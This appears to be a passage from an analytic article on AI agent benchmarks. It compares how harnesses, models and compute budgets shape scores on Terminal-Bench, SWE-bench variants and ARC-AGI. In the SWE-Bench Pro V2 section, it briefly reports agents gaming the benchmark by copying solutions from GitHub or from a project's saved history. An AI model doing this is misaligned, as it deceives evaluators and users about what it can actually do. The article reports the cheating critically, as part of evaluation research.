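Claude leads Astra by 8 points in OpenHands and trails by 30 in PI. Each task counts only once, and with 63 tasks the standard error of a difference between two scores near 50% is about 9 points, so Claude's lead in OpenHands could be luck. The 38-point swing between the two harnesses is about three times its own standard error, which makes it much harder to explain by luck.

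*Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) seems to find the opposite, but Ndzomga was testing whether a benchmark could be shorter. Across eight benchmarks and 33 harnesses, agents' rankings stayed stable under a change of harness even where their exact scores became hard to predict. Ndzomga chose a subset of tasks using agents from every harness but one, ranked the agents in the remaining harness on that subset, and compared the result with their ranking on the full benchmark. The best subsets ordered about 90% of agent pairs as the full benchmark did.

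This stability is across sets of tasks, so models can still change places between harnesses. If Claude beats Astra in OpenHands and Astra beats Claude in PI, a good subset of tasks would reproduce both results, and Ndzomga's measure would count both as correct. The subset's tasks are also part of the full benchmark, which makes agreement between the two more likely.

Ndzomga does offer a reason why models might keep their order, which is that it is hard to build a harness that lifts a weak model above a much stronger one. In simplified form,

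score in the new harness = α × old score + β + ε

where α and β are the same for every model, and ε is the part specific to one model. Let α be 0.8 and β be 10. Two models with old scores of 60 and 50 would then get 58 and 50, in the same order. If the new harness suits the weaker model, with an ε of +6 for it and −6 for the other, the scores become 52 and 56 and the order reverses. Had the weaker model started at 20, it would have reached only 32.

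The Terminal-Bench results fit this well. The top three models change places between harnesses, but Kimi is fourth and DeepSeek fifth in all four. The rank correlation between OpenHands and PI is 0.7 (1 means identical orders and −1 means opposite ones), even though the two harnesses have different leaders. On TUA-Bench, another of the three sets of tasks, the five models' scores are much closer together, and the rank correlation between the same two harnesses is −0.3. These figures are rough because there are only five models, but they suggest that changing the harness usually preserves the order of models that differ greatly in ability and often changes the order of models that are close.

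Starace's results show the same kind of reversal between two leading models. On the harder GAIA questions, the reported scores and differences imply that GPT-5.5 beat Gemini by about 76% to 69% in ReAct, while Gemini won by 86% to 82% in Planner-then-Executor.

The quality of the harnesses also matters. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) compared three harnesses, including Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent, on seven models. On its larger set of tasks, eight of the twelve differences between two harnesses for the same model were within 5 points. Differences of that size would not overturn a 20-point lead. The swings in Li and colleagues' study were much larger because some harnesses had defaults, such as PI's unlimited commands, that badly hurt particular models.

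Using each company's own harness doesn't settle the matter either. Claude Code was Claude's best harness on two of Li and colleagues' three sets of tasks, but Codex wasn't Astra's best on any of them. On Terminal-Bench, Claude's highest score was 57.1%, in OpenHands, and Astra's was 60.3%, in PI. The gap between the models had ranged from 8 points in Claude's favour to 30 in Astra's, but with each in its best harness, Astra led by two tasks out of 63.

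## SWE-bench: the model's share of a coding agent's score

SWE-bench is a family of tests in which an agent has to fix bugs in real software. Researchers have run many models in many harnesses on these tests, so the results are some of the best evidence on how much of a coding agent's score comes from its model. Estimates of the model's share of the variation in scores range from 2% to 88%. They differ mostly because the studies compared different harnesses and models, and partly because the studies calculated the share differently.

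### From SWE-bench to SWE-Bench Pro V2

Each task begins with an issue, a report of a fault or missing feature in a project on the code-hosting site GitHub. The agent gets the issue and the project's code from before the fix and has to change the code. The grader then runs tests that the agent hasn't seen.

The original SWE-bench of 2023 had 2,294 tasks, some with unclear instructions or faulty tests. In August 2024, OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified, a selection of 500 tasks that human reviewers had checked. Claude Opus 5 had solved 97% of them by September 2026, according to the *SWE-bench Verified* page of Vals AI, a company that tests models. Vals AI no longer runs new models on the benchmark because the scores are so close to the maximum.

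In 2025, the data company Scale AI built *SWE-Bench Pro*, a harder successor to SWE-bench. The company reported that an average solution changes 107 lines of code across four files, and that GPT-5, the best model at launch, solved 23.3% of the public tasks.

Errors in the benchmark caused some later failures. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) repaired or removed 480 of the 731 public tasks. In one of them, the agent had to list a Mac application whose details it couldn't read. The instruction led agents to answer "Sample.app", but the hidden test accepted only "Sample". V2 has 642 tasks, and Opus 5 solves 99.4% of them in Claude Code.

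V2 also makes cheating harder. On the older tasks, one model had copied solutions from GitHub in 351 passing attempts, and only 237 of those still passed after the researchers blocked the site. Cheating can also distort comparisons between harnesses. Morph, which sells tools for coding agents, describes a test in which Opus 4.6 found the answer in the project's saved history on 21 of 100 SWE-Bench Pro tasks. The test used mini-SWE-agent, a harness of about 100 lines whose only tool is a command line. The older SWE-Agent harness hides the saved history, so some of mini-SWE-agent's apparent advantage on such tasks could come from copying.

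### Dividing the variance between model and harness

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* that on long tasks, the harness often matters more than the choice among models of similar ability. The model receives only the information the harness gives it, including anything kept from earlier steps. They reason that a better model makes fewer mistakes, but that recovering from a mistake depends on the harness.

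The last step is too strong. In the logs that Li and colleagues studied, models usually repaired an error themselves once they could see it, so recovery depends on both. But the claim about scores could still be right, and Zhang and colleagues propose a way to test it. Each model's score in each harness is the sum of four numbers:

score = overall average + model effect + harness effect + interaction

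A model's effect is its average score across harnesses minus the overall average. A harness's effect is defined the same way, using its average across models. The interaction is what remains of a score after subtracting the overall average and both effects, and it shows whether a harness suits one model better than another. Each component's contribution to the variance is the average of its squared values.

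The Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *SWE-bench Verified Mini* page has a simple example. It uses 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and two harnesses, SWE-Agent, which is built for editing software projects, and the multi-purpose Generalist:

| Model | SWE-Agent | Generalist | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 68% | 34% | 51% |
| GPT-5 Medium | 46% | 12% | 29% |
| Average | 57% | 23% | 40% |

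The overall average is 40%. Sonnet's average is 11 points above it and GPT-5's is 11 below, so the model's part of the variance is 11² = 121. The harness averages are 17 points above and below, which gives 17² = 289. Each score is exactly the overall average plus the model and harness effects (for Sonnet in SWE-Agent, 40 + 11 + 17 = 68), so the interaction is zero. The total variance is 410, of which the harness accounts for about 70% and the model for about 30%.

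Both models lose at least half their score in the weaker harness, but Sonnet leads by 22 points in both harnesses. A harness can therefore have a large effect on scores without changing the ranking. The ranking changes only if switching harnesses affects one model's score so much more than the other's that the lead reverses.

The zero is partly luck, because most of the page's results are from single runs and each task is worth two points. Other models on the page do show an interaction. OpenAI's o4-mini, at low effort, scores 54% in SWE-Agent, which is higher than GPT-5, but only 6% in Generalist, which is lower. Across the 15 model settings run in both harnesses, the harness accounts for about 40% of the variance, the model for about 50% and the interaction for about 10%.

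For Sonnet, GPT-5 and o4-mini, the drops are much larger than the differences between the three models in either harness, as Zhang and colleagues point out. But across all the models on the page, scores in SWE-Agent differ by at least 48 points, as much as the largest drop.

### Three similar models in three harnesses

Teams put different amounts of effort into building the public harnesses, so Zhang and colleagues also ran a controlled experiment. They chose GPT-5.4, Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.1 because their scores on a coding leaderboard were within a point of one another. Each model attempted 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified twice in each of three harnesses, with a limit of 50 steps.

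The minimal harness kept the whole history, passed on raw error messages and never retried a failed tool. The improved one shortened the history, retrieved relevant earlier steps, explained errors clearly and retried failed tools. The full one also checked the agent's work after every step, watched for repeated actions and could return to an earlier state. The average scores were:

| Model | Minimal | Improved | Full |
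|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5% | 56.5% | 65.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0% | 58.5% | 63.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0% | 59.0% | 60.5% |

Zhang and colleagues calculated each model's variance across harnesses, which averaged 18.5 squared points, and each harness's variance across models, which averaged 2.4. They report the ratio, 7.8, as evidence for their claim.

Both averages include the interaction between harness and model. *MedicalHarness* (2026), a study of medical agents, points out this property of the method. Here the harness effect is 16.7, the model effect is 0.6 and the interaction is 1.8, so the ratio is (16.7 + 1.8) / (0.6 + 1.8). When the interaction is counted separately, the harness accounts for 88% of the variance, the model for 3% and the interaction for 9%.

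Each model came first in one of the three harnesses. Zhang and colleagues count six reversals among the nine ways to compare a pair of models across a pair of harnesses. Two depend on Kimi's half-point lead over GPT-5.4 in the improved harness, which is one extra success in 200 attempts. The other four are a little firmer, but most of the differences behind them are only two or three points.

In the logs, agents using the minimal harness often found a plausible fix but then ran out of steps, lost track of what they had learned or broke something else. The full harness caught failed edits and test commands that hadn't tested anything, so agents could correct them before submitting.

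Even the full harness may have been weak. Using mini-SWE-agent, Vals AI measured 78.2% for GPT-5.4, 76.2% for Kimi K2.6 and 76.4% for GLM-5.1 on all 500 tasks, 11 to 16 points more than the same models scored in the full harness. The task sets differ, and Zhang and colleagues limited each reply to 4,096 tokens and the full harness's context to 32,000. Either limit could have lowered the scores. The experiment shows that improving a poor harness can matter much more than choosing among three similar models, but it is weaker evidence about choosing among good harnesses.

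### Large gaps in public scores

Zhang and colleagues' best-known example is Claude Opus 4.5, which scored 45.9% on SWE-Bench Pro in Scale AI's standard harness and 55.4% in Claude Code. This 9.5-point gap is almost twice the 4.9 points that separated the six leading models in the standard harness.

Part of that gap probably comes from weaknesses in the standard harness or its settings. *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, from the non-profit Center for AI Safety, reports that Opus 4.5 scored 51.4% in Terminus-2, a harness that gives the model only a command line. If the scores are comparable, this very simple harness closes more than half of the 9.5-point gap. The paper also lists Anthropic's reported score as 51.6%, so the 55.4% may be somewhat high.

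Epoch AI reported that switching only the harness changed SWE-bench Verified scores by up to 11 points for GPT-5 and up to 15 for Kimi K2 Thinking, and called the harness the biggest single influence on overall performance. A typical change of harness would matter less, since these are the largest gaps for each model. But the gaps are too large to blame on chance, because a study cited in *What Does a Harness Buy?* found that ten repeated runs of one unchanged agent on this test can differ by up to six points.

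Changing the harness can also change how models rank. On 45 tasks from SWE-bench, *When Agents Fail* (2026) found that DeepSeek V4 Flash Preview beat a MiniMax model in the Codex harness but lost to it in OpenCode.

### Small harness effects on SWE-Bench Pro V2

Dan and colleagues found a much smaller effect when they ran three open-weight models in three working harnesses on all 642 tasks of V2. mini-SWE-agent gives the model only a command line and stops any command after 30 seconds. PI and OpenCode add tools for reading, searching and editing files, and have no such limit.

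| Model | mini-SWE-agent | PI | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 95.6% | 96.6% | 96.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 97.5% | 96.0% | 97.7% |
| Inkling | 89.9% | 84.1% | 91.6% |

For GLM and Kimi, the only statistically significant difference is Kimi's 1.7-point gap between PI and OpenCode. Inkling, however, scores 6 to 8 points lower with PI. Dan and colleagues then split the variance of the individual results, counting each task as solved or failed. The task explains 32% of the variance, the model 2.7%, the harness 0.3%, and the interaction between model and harness 0.4%. The remaining 65% is variation between runs on particular tasks.

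The model also matters more than the harness on V2's 51 hard tasks, where the nine combinations score between 41% and 88% and a harness has more room to help. On these tasks, the model accounts for about 88% of the variance in the average scores, the harness for 7% and the interaction for 6%. The limited room for improvement at the high scores above therefore doesn't explain why the model matters more, although Inkling's low scores account for most of the model's share.

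*What Does a Harness Buy?* supports Dan and colleagues' finding with a control that most studies lack. Liu and Han reran the same model in the same harness and counted how many tasks changed from pass to fail or the reverse. On the 45 hardest tasks of SWE-bench Verified, the median rerun changed 13% of outcomes, as did the median change of harness. On a set of 445 tasks, the average scores of Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent across four models differed by 0.2 points.

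Liu and Han did find some large effects. Qwen3.8-27B scored 8 to 9 points lower in OpenCode than in the other two harnesses, apparently because OpenCode doesn't ask the model to continue when a reply reaches the length limit. But DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 14 points higher in OpenCode than in mini-SWE-agent on the 45 hard tasks. Whether OpenCode helps or hurts therefore depends on the model, so anyone choosing it needs to test it with the model they plan to use.

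Using the developer's own harness doesn't reliably raise a model's score. *SWE-Serve* (2026) tested agents on 53 tasks from the software that runs AI models for users. GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5 both scored 75.5% in mini-SWE-agent. Sol scored 73.6% in OpenAI's Codex, and Opus 5 scored 69.8% in Anthropic's Claude Code. On its own tasks, METR (2026) likewise found no significant advantage for Claude Code or Codex.

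### Do stronger models need less help?

The gaps between harnesses have generally shrunk as models have improved. Guo and colleagues collected public results on SWE-bench Verified in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, scored from 33.6% to 53.6% across six harnesses. Opus 4.5 scored 76.8% in mini-SWE-agent, 77.6% in the much larger OpenHands and 80.9% in Anthropic's own harness. The settings vary, so the comparison is rough.

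In *Beyond the Model*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested the pattern by running five Qwen and five DeepSeek models in both mini-SWE-agent and the more complex OpenCode on 300 SWE-Bench Pro tasks. OpenCode's advantage fell from 6 points for the weakest Qwen model to 2.67 for the strongest.

The DeepSeek results were less regular. OpenCode hardly helped the oldest model, R1, or the strongest, V4-Pro (34.3% against 33.7%), but it helped the models in between more. Hu and colleagues suggest that a weak model can't use a complex harness well and a strong one doesn't need it. But V4-Pro still failed two thirds of the tasks, so it lacked something that OpenCode didn't supply.

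OpenHands's lead over mini-SWE-agent shrank from 13.6 points with Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 5.5 with Claude Sonnet 4 in the public scores that Hu and colleagues compare. Part of this decline could be because a stronger model leaves fewer failures to fix. But the lead also shrank as a share of the tasks that mini-SWE-agent had failed, from 29% to 16%, so having fewer failures to fix doesn't explain all of it.

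CAIS found the same pattern when it tested three sizes of GPT-5.4 on SWE-Bench Pro. Switching the harness from Terminus-2 to Codex added 4 points for the full model, 12 for mini and 15 for nano, the smallest. A small model in Codex roughly matched the full model in Terminus-2.

On more open-ended work, Hu and colleagues found the opposite. ProgramBench asks an agent to rebuild a program from scratch, using the original program to learn what it does. GitTaskBench asks it to carry out varied jobs with the help of existing code. On both tests, OpenCode gave little consistent help to weaker models but helped the strongest ones. On all 200 ProgramBench tasks, the scores were:

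| Model | mini-SWE-agent | OpenCode | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.7-Max | 42.9% | 51.7% | 52.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 45.1% | 52.5% | 52.8% |

To fix an issue, an agent usually finds the fault, edits a few functions and runs the tests. Rebuilding a program takes much more planning. On one ProgramBench task, Qwen in mini-SWE-agent ran the original program 133 times to see how it behaved but missed much of what it did, and its copy passed only 25% of the tests. In a harness that Hu and colleagues built to direct this exploration, Qwen ran the program 43 times and its copy passed 68%. On another task, Qwen stopped after three runs in mini-SWE-agent but made 45 in the new harness, and its score rose from 62% to 75%.

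The two additions that helped most in that harness were a set of tools for handling files and the ability to give copies of the model specific jobs, such as comparing the agent's program with the original. These jobs suited ProgramBench unusually well, so the same additions might help less elsewhere. Using copies with general roles, such as "architecture design", lowered the scores.

Shortening the history also lowered Qwen's score by 4.9 points and DeepSeek's by 3.9, although compaction had probably helped GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3. This may be because the game rules an agent has to remember fit in a short note, while a program's detailed requirements may not.

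Hu and colleagues tested only two model families, with private reasoning switched off. Models may also have been trained heavily on tasks like those in SWE-bench and therefore need less help with them. If so, the shrinking gains reflect this training as well as general ability, and a strong model could still need a good harness for unfamiliar work.

### Why the studies disagree

The same calculation on each study's average scores gives very different shares:

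| Comparison | Harness | Model | Interaction | Total variance (squared points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verified Mini, Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 | 70% | 30% | 0% | 410 |
| Zhang and colleagues | 88% | 3% | 9% | 19 |
| Pro V2, all three models | 9% | 80% | 11% | 18 |
| Pro V2, without Inkling | 17% | 33% | 50% | 0.6 |
| ProgramBench, Hu and colleagues | 97% | 2% | 1% | 16 |

The quality of the harnesses explains much of this. On Verified Mini, o3 solves 46% of tasks in SWE-Agent and none in Generalist. Since the model is the same in both, something in the Generalist harness prevents it from completing the tasks. Liu and Han cite a clearer case, in which one harness scored 19.1% with a basic connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a complete one. Dan and colleagues prevented some problems of this kind by repairing the task environments in which PI or OpenCode would not install.

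A comparison of harnesses will show a large effect if it includes one that barely works, but usually not if all of them are good. Developers therefore can't safely judge a model by its score in an untested harness. The results also suggest that, for fixing issues, replacing one good harness with another will seldom bring a large gain. On ProgramBench, too, almost the whole harness effect comes from the gap between mini-SWE-agent and the two commercial-style products, OpenCode and Claude Code, which are less than a point apart.

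The model's share depends just as much on the range of models tested. Zhang and colleagues chose three models because they had nearly equal scores, so the model's share was likely to be small. Dan and colleagues included Inkling, which averages about 8 points less than the other two models. Without it, the model's share falls from 80% to 33%. The remaining variance is so small that most of it is probably noise, so the shares mean little unless the total variance is also given. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026), which covers many benchmarks, found that scores varied 5.2 times as much across its models as across its harnesses.

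Zhang and colleagues say their claim would be false if, on long tasks, scores varied more between comparable models than between harnesses. The V2 results meet that condition if Inkling counts as comparable to GLM and Kimi. Without Inkling, the variance between models is still slightly larger than the variance between harnesses, but both are too small to settle the question. Zhang and colleagues admit they have no firm definition of "comparable", so the claim is hard to refute.

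Some of the disagreement is only about what to divide by. Dan and colleagues' figure of 2.7% for the model looks tiny beside 80%, but both describe the same nine combinations. An average over 642 tasks smooths out the differences between tasks and most of the luck in each attempt. A single result keeps both. If agents solve a share p of the tasks, and a pass counts as 1 and a failure as 0, the variance of a single result is

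p(1 − p)

With p at 93.9%, the average for the nine combinations, this is 0.057, or about 570 squared points. The variance between the models' averages is 14.7 squared points, which is 2.6% of 570 and 80% of the 18 in the table. With the same conversion, Zhang and colleagues' harness effect falls from 88% of the variance in average scores to about 0.7% of the variance in single results, not far from the 0.3% on V2.

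The choice of model or harness can matter even if it explains only a small share of the variation in single results. Whether an agent fixes a particular fault depends mostly on how hard the fault is, and a slightly better model or harness won't change the odds much. But for a company with 10,000 faults to fix, a five-point increase in the average success rate means 500 more of them fixed.

### What a locked-harness comparison can show

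When two models run in the same harness, its general effect raises or lowers both scores equally and cancels out of the difference:

difference in scores = difference in model effects + difference in interactions

A locked-harness comparison therefore removes the largest source of unfairness in the Verified Mini figures. Sonnet scores 22 points higher than GPT-5 when both run in the same harness, whether Generalist or SWE-Agent, but comparing Sonnet in Generalist (34%) with GPT-5 in SWE-Agent (46%) would put GPT-5 ahead by 12 points.

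Even when two models are tested in the same harness, which one scores higher can depend on the harness chosen. GPT-5.4 beats GLM-5.1 by 2 points in Zhang and colleagues' improved harness but loses to it by 2 in the full one. Both are proper locked-harness results, but neither shows which model is better in general. As on Terminal-Bench, a large lead is more likely to hold when the harness changes.

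A locked-harness score does not measure the best a model can do. Vals AI uses mini-SWE-agent for nearly all its entries and says that better harnesses may exist for particular models. The developer's own product is not necessarily better. On Vals AI's page, GPT-5.5 solves 82.6% of SWE-bench Verified in mini-SWE-agent but 76.4% in OpenAI's Codex. Epoch AI recommends using a standard harness to compare models, and using leading products such as Claude Code to find out what the most advanced AI can do.

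Scores from a shared harness are comparable only if the other conditions also match. Morph points out that some entries on Scale AI's standard SWE-Bench Pro ranking had a limit of 50 turns and others 250. The top three entries also ran in mini-SWE-agent, unlike the rest. Small leads should be interpreted cautiously even when all the conditions match. The top three models on Vals AI's page are Opus 5, an August version of DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol, and the gap between first and third is only four tasks out of 500.

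Zhang and colleagues want anyone who publishes a score to attach a "Harness Card". It would list the agent's time and step limits, its tools and what it may do without permission. It would also describe how the harness manages context, when it retries or stops, what it records and how it checks the work. Readers could then see whether two scores came from runs under the same conditions, although the card wouldn't show how much any difference mattered.

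To measure that, they ask for tests of at least two models in at least two harnesses, with the same tasks and limits. The results would include the variance from each source and the number of ranking reversals. Liu and Han's work suggests adding a rerun of each combination, so readers can tell whether a reversal is due to chance. The cost need not be prohibitive. Zhang and colleagues spent about $216 on model calls to test three models in three harnesses, with two runs of 100 tasks.

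## ARC-AGI-1 and Terminal-Bench: the effect of the budget

In December 2024, a preview version of OpenAI's o3 model scored 87.5% on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles, at an estimated cost of $4,560 a task. At about $26 a task, it scored 75.7%. A year later, ARC Prize tested GPT-5.2 Pro, which scored 90.5% at $11.64 a task. A bigger budget can raise a score as much as a better harness can, and the same budget buys a higher score each year.

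### What the extra money bought

*ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) describes the format of ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. The solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids and has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The solver then applies the rule to a new grid and gets two attempts. Unlike the games in ARC-AGI-3, these puzzles require no exploration.

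ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) gives the results of two runs on the same 100 semi-private puzzles:

| | Smaller run | Larger run |
|---|---|---|
| Samples per puzzle | 6 | 1,024 |
| Tokens in total | 33.5 million | 5.7 billion |
| Estimated total cost | $2,680 | $456,000 |
| Time per puzzle | 1.3 minutes | 13.8 minutes |
| Score | 75.7% | 87.5% |

The larger run cost about $453,000 more and gained 11.8 points, or roughly $38,000 for each extra puzzle solved. ARC Prize had paid people about $5 a puzzle. Even with 1,024 samples, o3 failed about 9% of a separate set of 400 public puzzles, including some that people find easy.

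The dollar figures are estimates because OpenAI never sold this version of o3. ARC Prize recalculated them in March 2025 using o1-pro's price, and in December 2025 it switched to o3-pro's price of $80 per million tokens. Both revisions changed the run's estimated cost but not its score or token count. The o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 was a different model and did worse.

### Different leaders at different prices

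By August 2025, several cheaper models had results on ARC-AGI-1. Combining the o3 runs with the figures in The Decoder's *Grok 4 edges out GPT-5 in complex reasoning benchmark ARC-AGI* gives a different leader at each of these spending limits:

| Limit per puzzle | Leader | Score | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.25 | GPT-5 Mini | 54.3% | $0.12 |
| $0.75 | GPT-5 | 65.7% | $0.51 |
| $10 | Grok 4 | about 68% | about $1 |
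| $100 | o3 preview, smaller run | 75.7% | $26 |
| None | o3 preview, larger run | 87.5% | $4,560 |

On ARC-AGI-1, Grok 4 was the frontier model within a budget of $10 a puzzle, but the o3 preview, which was eight months old and not for sale, still led when there was no cost limit. GPT-5.2 Pro took the overall lead that December, but its record run cost $11.64 a puzzle and would have exceeded a strict $10 limit.

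### ARC Prize's $10,000 cap

ARC Prize limits how much a ranked run can cost. In 2024, its public leaderboard accepted runs that cost up to $10,000. o3's $2,680 run qualified for first place. Its $456,000 run cost about 46 times the limit and did not qualify, but ARC Prize published both results.

ARC Prize's current policy is formally stricter, capping each run on the semi-private tasks at $10,000. Yet in September 2026 ARC Prize published runs of GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 that cost up to almost $50,000. A version of the policy written after that test warns that some results verified earlier may not meet its criteria, which technically covers the Astra runs. In practice, ARC Prize seems willing to waive the cap for an important model.

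A fixed cap on the cost of a run also allows less per task on a test with more tasks. The cap works out to $100 a puzzle on ARC-AGI-1, $83 on the 120 semi-private puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, a harder version in the same format, and $182 a game on ARC-AGI-3. It covers only the cost of running a system, so teams that submit their own systems may spend any amount on training the model beforehand.

Entrants to ARC Prize's annual contest on Kaggle, a website for data-science competitions, have much smaller budgets. The winning team in 2025, NVARC, scored 24% on ARC-AGI-2 at 20 cents a puzzle, about 1/400 of what the $10,000 cap would allow. Grok 4 scored 16% in August at $2 to $4 a puzzle, but the contest uses a different set of puzzles, and NVARC built its system specifically for them.

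The company Poetiq built a harness that raised Gemini 3 Pro's score on ARC-AGI-2 from 31% to 54%, and its cost from $0.81 to $31 a puzzle. Such harnesses make the model improve its answer repeatedly using feedback on each version, so much of the gain depends on paying for the extra rounds. According to Poetiq, Claude Opus 4.5 reached a similar score in the same harness for about $60 a puzzle. Both systems would fit under the $10,000 cap but are too expensive to compete on Kaggle.

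### More memory on Terminal-Bench 2.0

An agent that writes and runs programs also needs memory and processing power. Terminal-Bench 2.0, an earlier version of the command-line benchmark, recommends an amount of each for every task. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) reports that the company's scores didn't match the official leaderboard. Up to 6% of tasks were failing because of infrastructure errors, most of which had little to do with the model.

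The cause was how Anthropic enforced the resource recommendations. Each task runs in a container, an isolated part of a machine. The operator sets the resources guaranteed to a container and the limit at which the system shuts it down. Anthropic had set both to the recommended amount, so a run ended if a program exceeded that amount even briefly. The provider behind the official leaderboard lets containers exceed the recommendation temporarily.

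Anthropic then tested six resource settings, from strict enforcement to no limit at all, with the same Claude model, harness and tasks each time. The reported changes at three of them were:

| Machine resources | Infrastructure errors | Success rate compared with strict limits |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended amount, strictly enforced | 5.8% | – |
| Three times that amount | 2.1% | about 2 points higher, within noise |
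| No limit | 0.5% | 6 points higher |

Tripling the resources (middle row) prevented most of the crashes but barely changed the success rate, since most of the agents that had crashed were going to fail anyway. Fewer crashes therefore explain only part of the 6-point rise in success between the first and last rows, even though errors fell by a similar amount, 5.3 points.

Beyond that point, errors fell by only another 1.6 points while success rose by almost 4. Even if every avoided crash had become a success, more than 2 points of the increase would remain unexplained. Anthropic attributes the rest to approaches that need a lot of memory, such as installing large software packages or running heavy tests.

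One task, which involves fitting a statistical model called a Bayesian network, shows how memory limits can affect a ranking. Some AI models start by installing the usual Python packages for data science. Under a tight limit, the container runs out of memory during the installation, before the agent has written any of its solution. Other models write the mathematics themselves using only Python's standard library, which needs much less memory. This gives them an advantage under a tight limit that disappears under a generous one.

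For Terminal-Bench 2.0, Anthropic suggests guaranteeing each container the recommended resources and shutting it down only when it uses about three times that amount. This prevents most crashes without making the tasks noticeably easier. Anthropic also advises scepticism about leads of less than 3 points unless the testers have documented and matched their setups. The 2.1-point lead over Fable 5.1 that OpenAI reported for GPT-6 Astra on the later Terminal-Bench 4.0 would fall below that threshold.

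The effect was smaller on SWE-bench because its tasks need fewer resources. Five times the memory raised the score by only 1.54 points across 227 problems, with ten attempts at each. Other Claude models also scored higher on Terminal-Bench with more resources, though the gains varied, but Anthropic hasn't rigorously tested other companies' models.

### Similar scores, very different token counts

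Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, looked at how many tokens different harnesses use to get similar results. They ran two models, Qwen 3.6 Plus and MiniMax M2.5, in three open-source harnesses on 50 tasks from a related benchmark, Terminal-Bench Pro. Every run had a limit of 15 minutes. To get the tokens per solved task, they added up the tokens from all 50 runs, including failures, and divided by the number of successes:

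| Harness | Qwen: solved | Qwen: tokens per solved task | MiniMax: solved | MiniMax: tokens per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goose | 48% | 28,000 | 38% | 37,000 |
| OpenHands | 50% | 841,000 | 46% | 843,000 |
| OpenCode | 50% | 1,148,000 | 46% | 1,547,000 |

OpenCode used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as Goose, but with the same model, success rates differed by at most 8 points. The paper's breakdown of failures gives slightly different counts of solved tasks, which imply a gap of up to 10 points. With 50 tasks, even the largest difference could be due to chance.

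The 40-fold figure is probably too high. With Qwen, Goose's total is about 13,500 tokens per attempt over 18 turns, or roughly 750 a turn, compared with about 26,000 a turn for OpenCode. An agent resends its instructions at every turn, and 750 tokens would hardly cover them, so Goose's total may leave out repeated text. Vats and Golev consider the ratio robust because it rests on totals, but they also list differences in token accounting among its likely causes.

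The difference in cost would be smaller still, because providers charge much less for text the server has already processed. If 90% of OpenCode's tokens were repeated text at a tenth of the normal price and none of Goose's were, a 40-fold difference in tokens would be about an eightfold difference in cost, ignoring the higher price of output.

The comparison between OpenHands and OpenCode is more reliable because Vats and Golev counted tokens the same way for both. OpenCode used 36% more tokens per solved task than OpenHands with Qwen and 83% more with MiniMax, at the same success rates.

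A larger budget wouldn't help every harness equally. With Qwen, Goose hit a time or turn limit on 4 of the 50 tasks and usually stopped on its own when stuck, while OpenHands hit a limit on 11. If those limits were the only obstacle, removing them could raise OpenHands' score by up to 22 points and Goose's by up to 8.

### How fast a given score gets cheaper

The date affects what any budget can buy. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, a report for Epoch AI, estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. If a score costs c dollars today, reaching it m months from now should cost

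c × 13^(−m/12)

If the cost falls 13-fold a year, it halves in about 3.2 months (12 × ln 2 / ln 13). A system that costs $40 a task would then fit a $10 limit in six and a half months. At the same rate, the cost of o3's $456,000 run should have fallen below ARC Prize's cap after about 18 months.

GPT-5.2 Pro scored higher than o3 at about 1/390 of the cost per puzzle, less than 12 months later. Part of the reason may be that prices fall fastest for scores that models have only just reached. The report summary by Roodman and Bye (2026), *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, puts the initial fall at 66% a quarter, or 75-fold a year, slowing to 32% a quarter, or 4.7-fold a year, after two years. The o3 run was also an unusually expensive starting point because it used 1,024 samples per puzzle.

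Their main example is GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions that Artificial Analysis dropped from its index in September. A score of 75% cost 30 cents a question with o3 and, less than 18 months later, four hundredths of a cent with GPT-5.6 Luna. Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing* gives the score as 81.25%. The two figures agree if the 75% is corrected for guessing. Each question has four possible answers, so a model that knows the answer to 75% of the questions and guesses the rest scores 75 + 25/4 = 81.25% on average.

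Other studies found slower price declines. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that a given level of performance was getting 5 to 10 times cheaper a year. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, used posted prices for 3,208 models and found that quality-adjusted prices fell by 0.73 log points a year, or about half. At that rate, prices take more than 11 months to halve, compared with 3.2 months in the estimate above.

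Roodman tracked the cheapest way to reach a given score, which drops as soon as one company releases a cheap model, while Zhu's index covers the wider market, where many sellers keep their old prices. Zhu's index is also sensitive to the choice of benchmarks. Leaving out benchmarks whose questions may have leaked into training data changed the estimate by 0.49 log points a year, even though the ranking of the models hardly changed.

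Zhu also found that the price buyers pay per completed task had stopped falling, because reasoning models increased the number of tokens per task faster than token prices fell. Both findings can be true, since matching last year's score gets cheaper while a customer who always buys the newest model at high effort may pay as much as before.

This could mean that the frontier advances only because people spend more. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tested this by excluding models that cost more than a set limit. Capability doubled about every three months even under the tightest limit. One weakness of the test is that AI may succeed mainly on the cheaper tasks of any given length.

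### Cost per task in 2026

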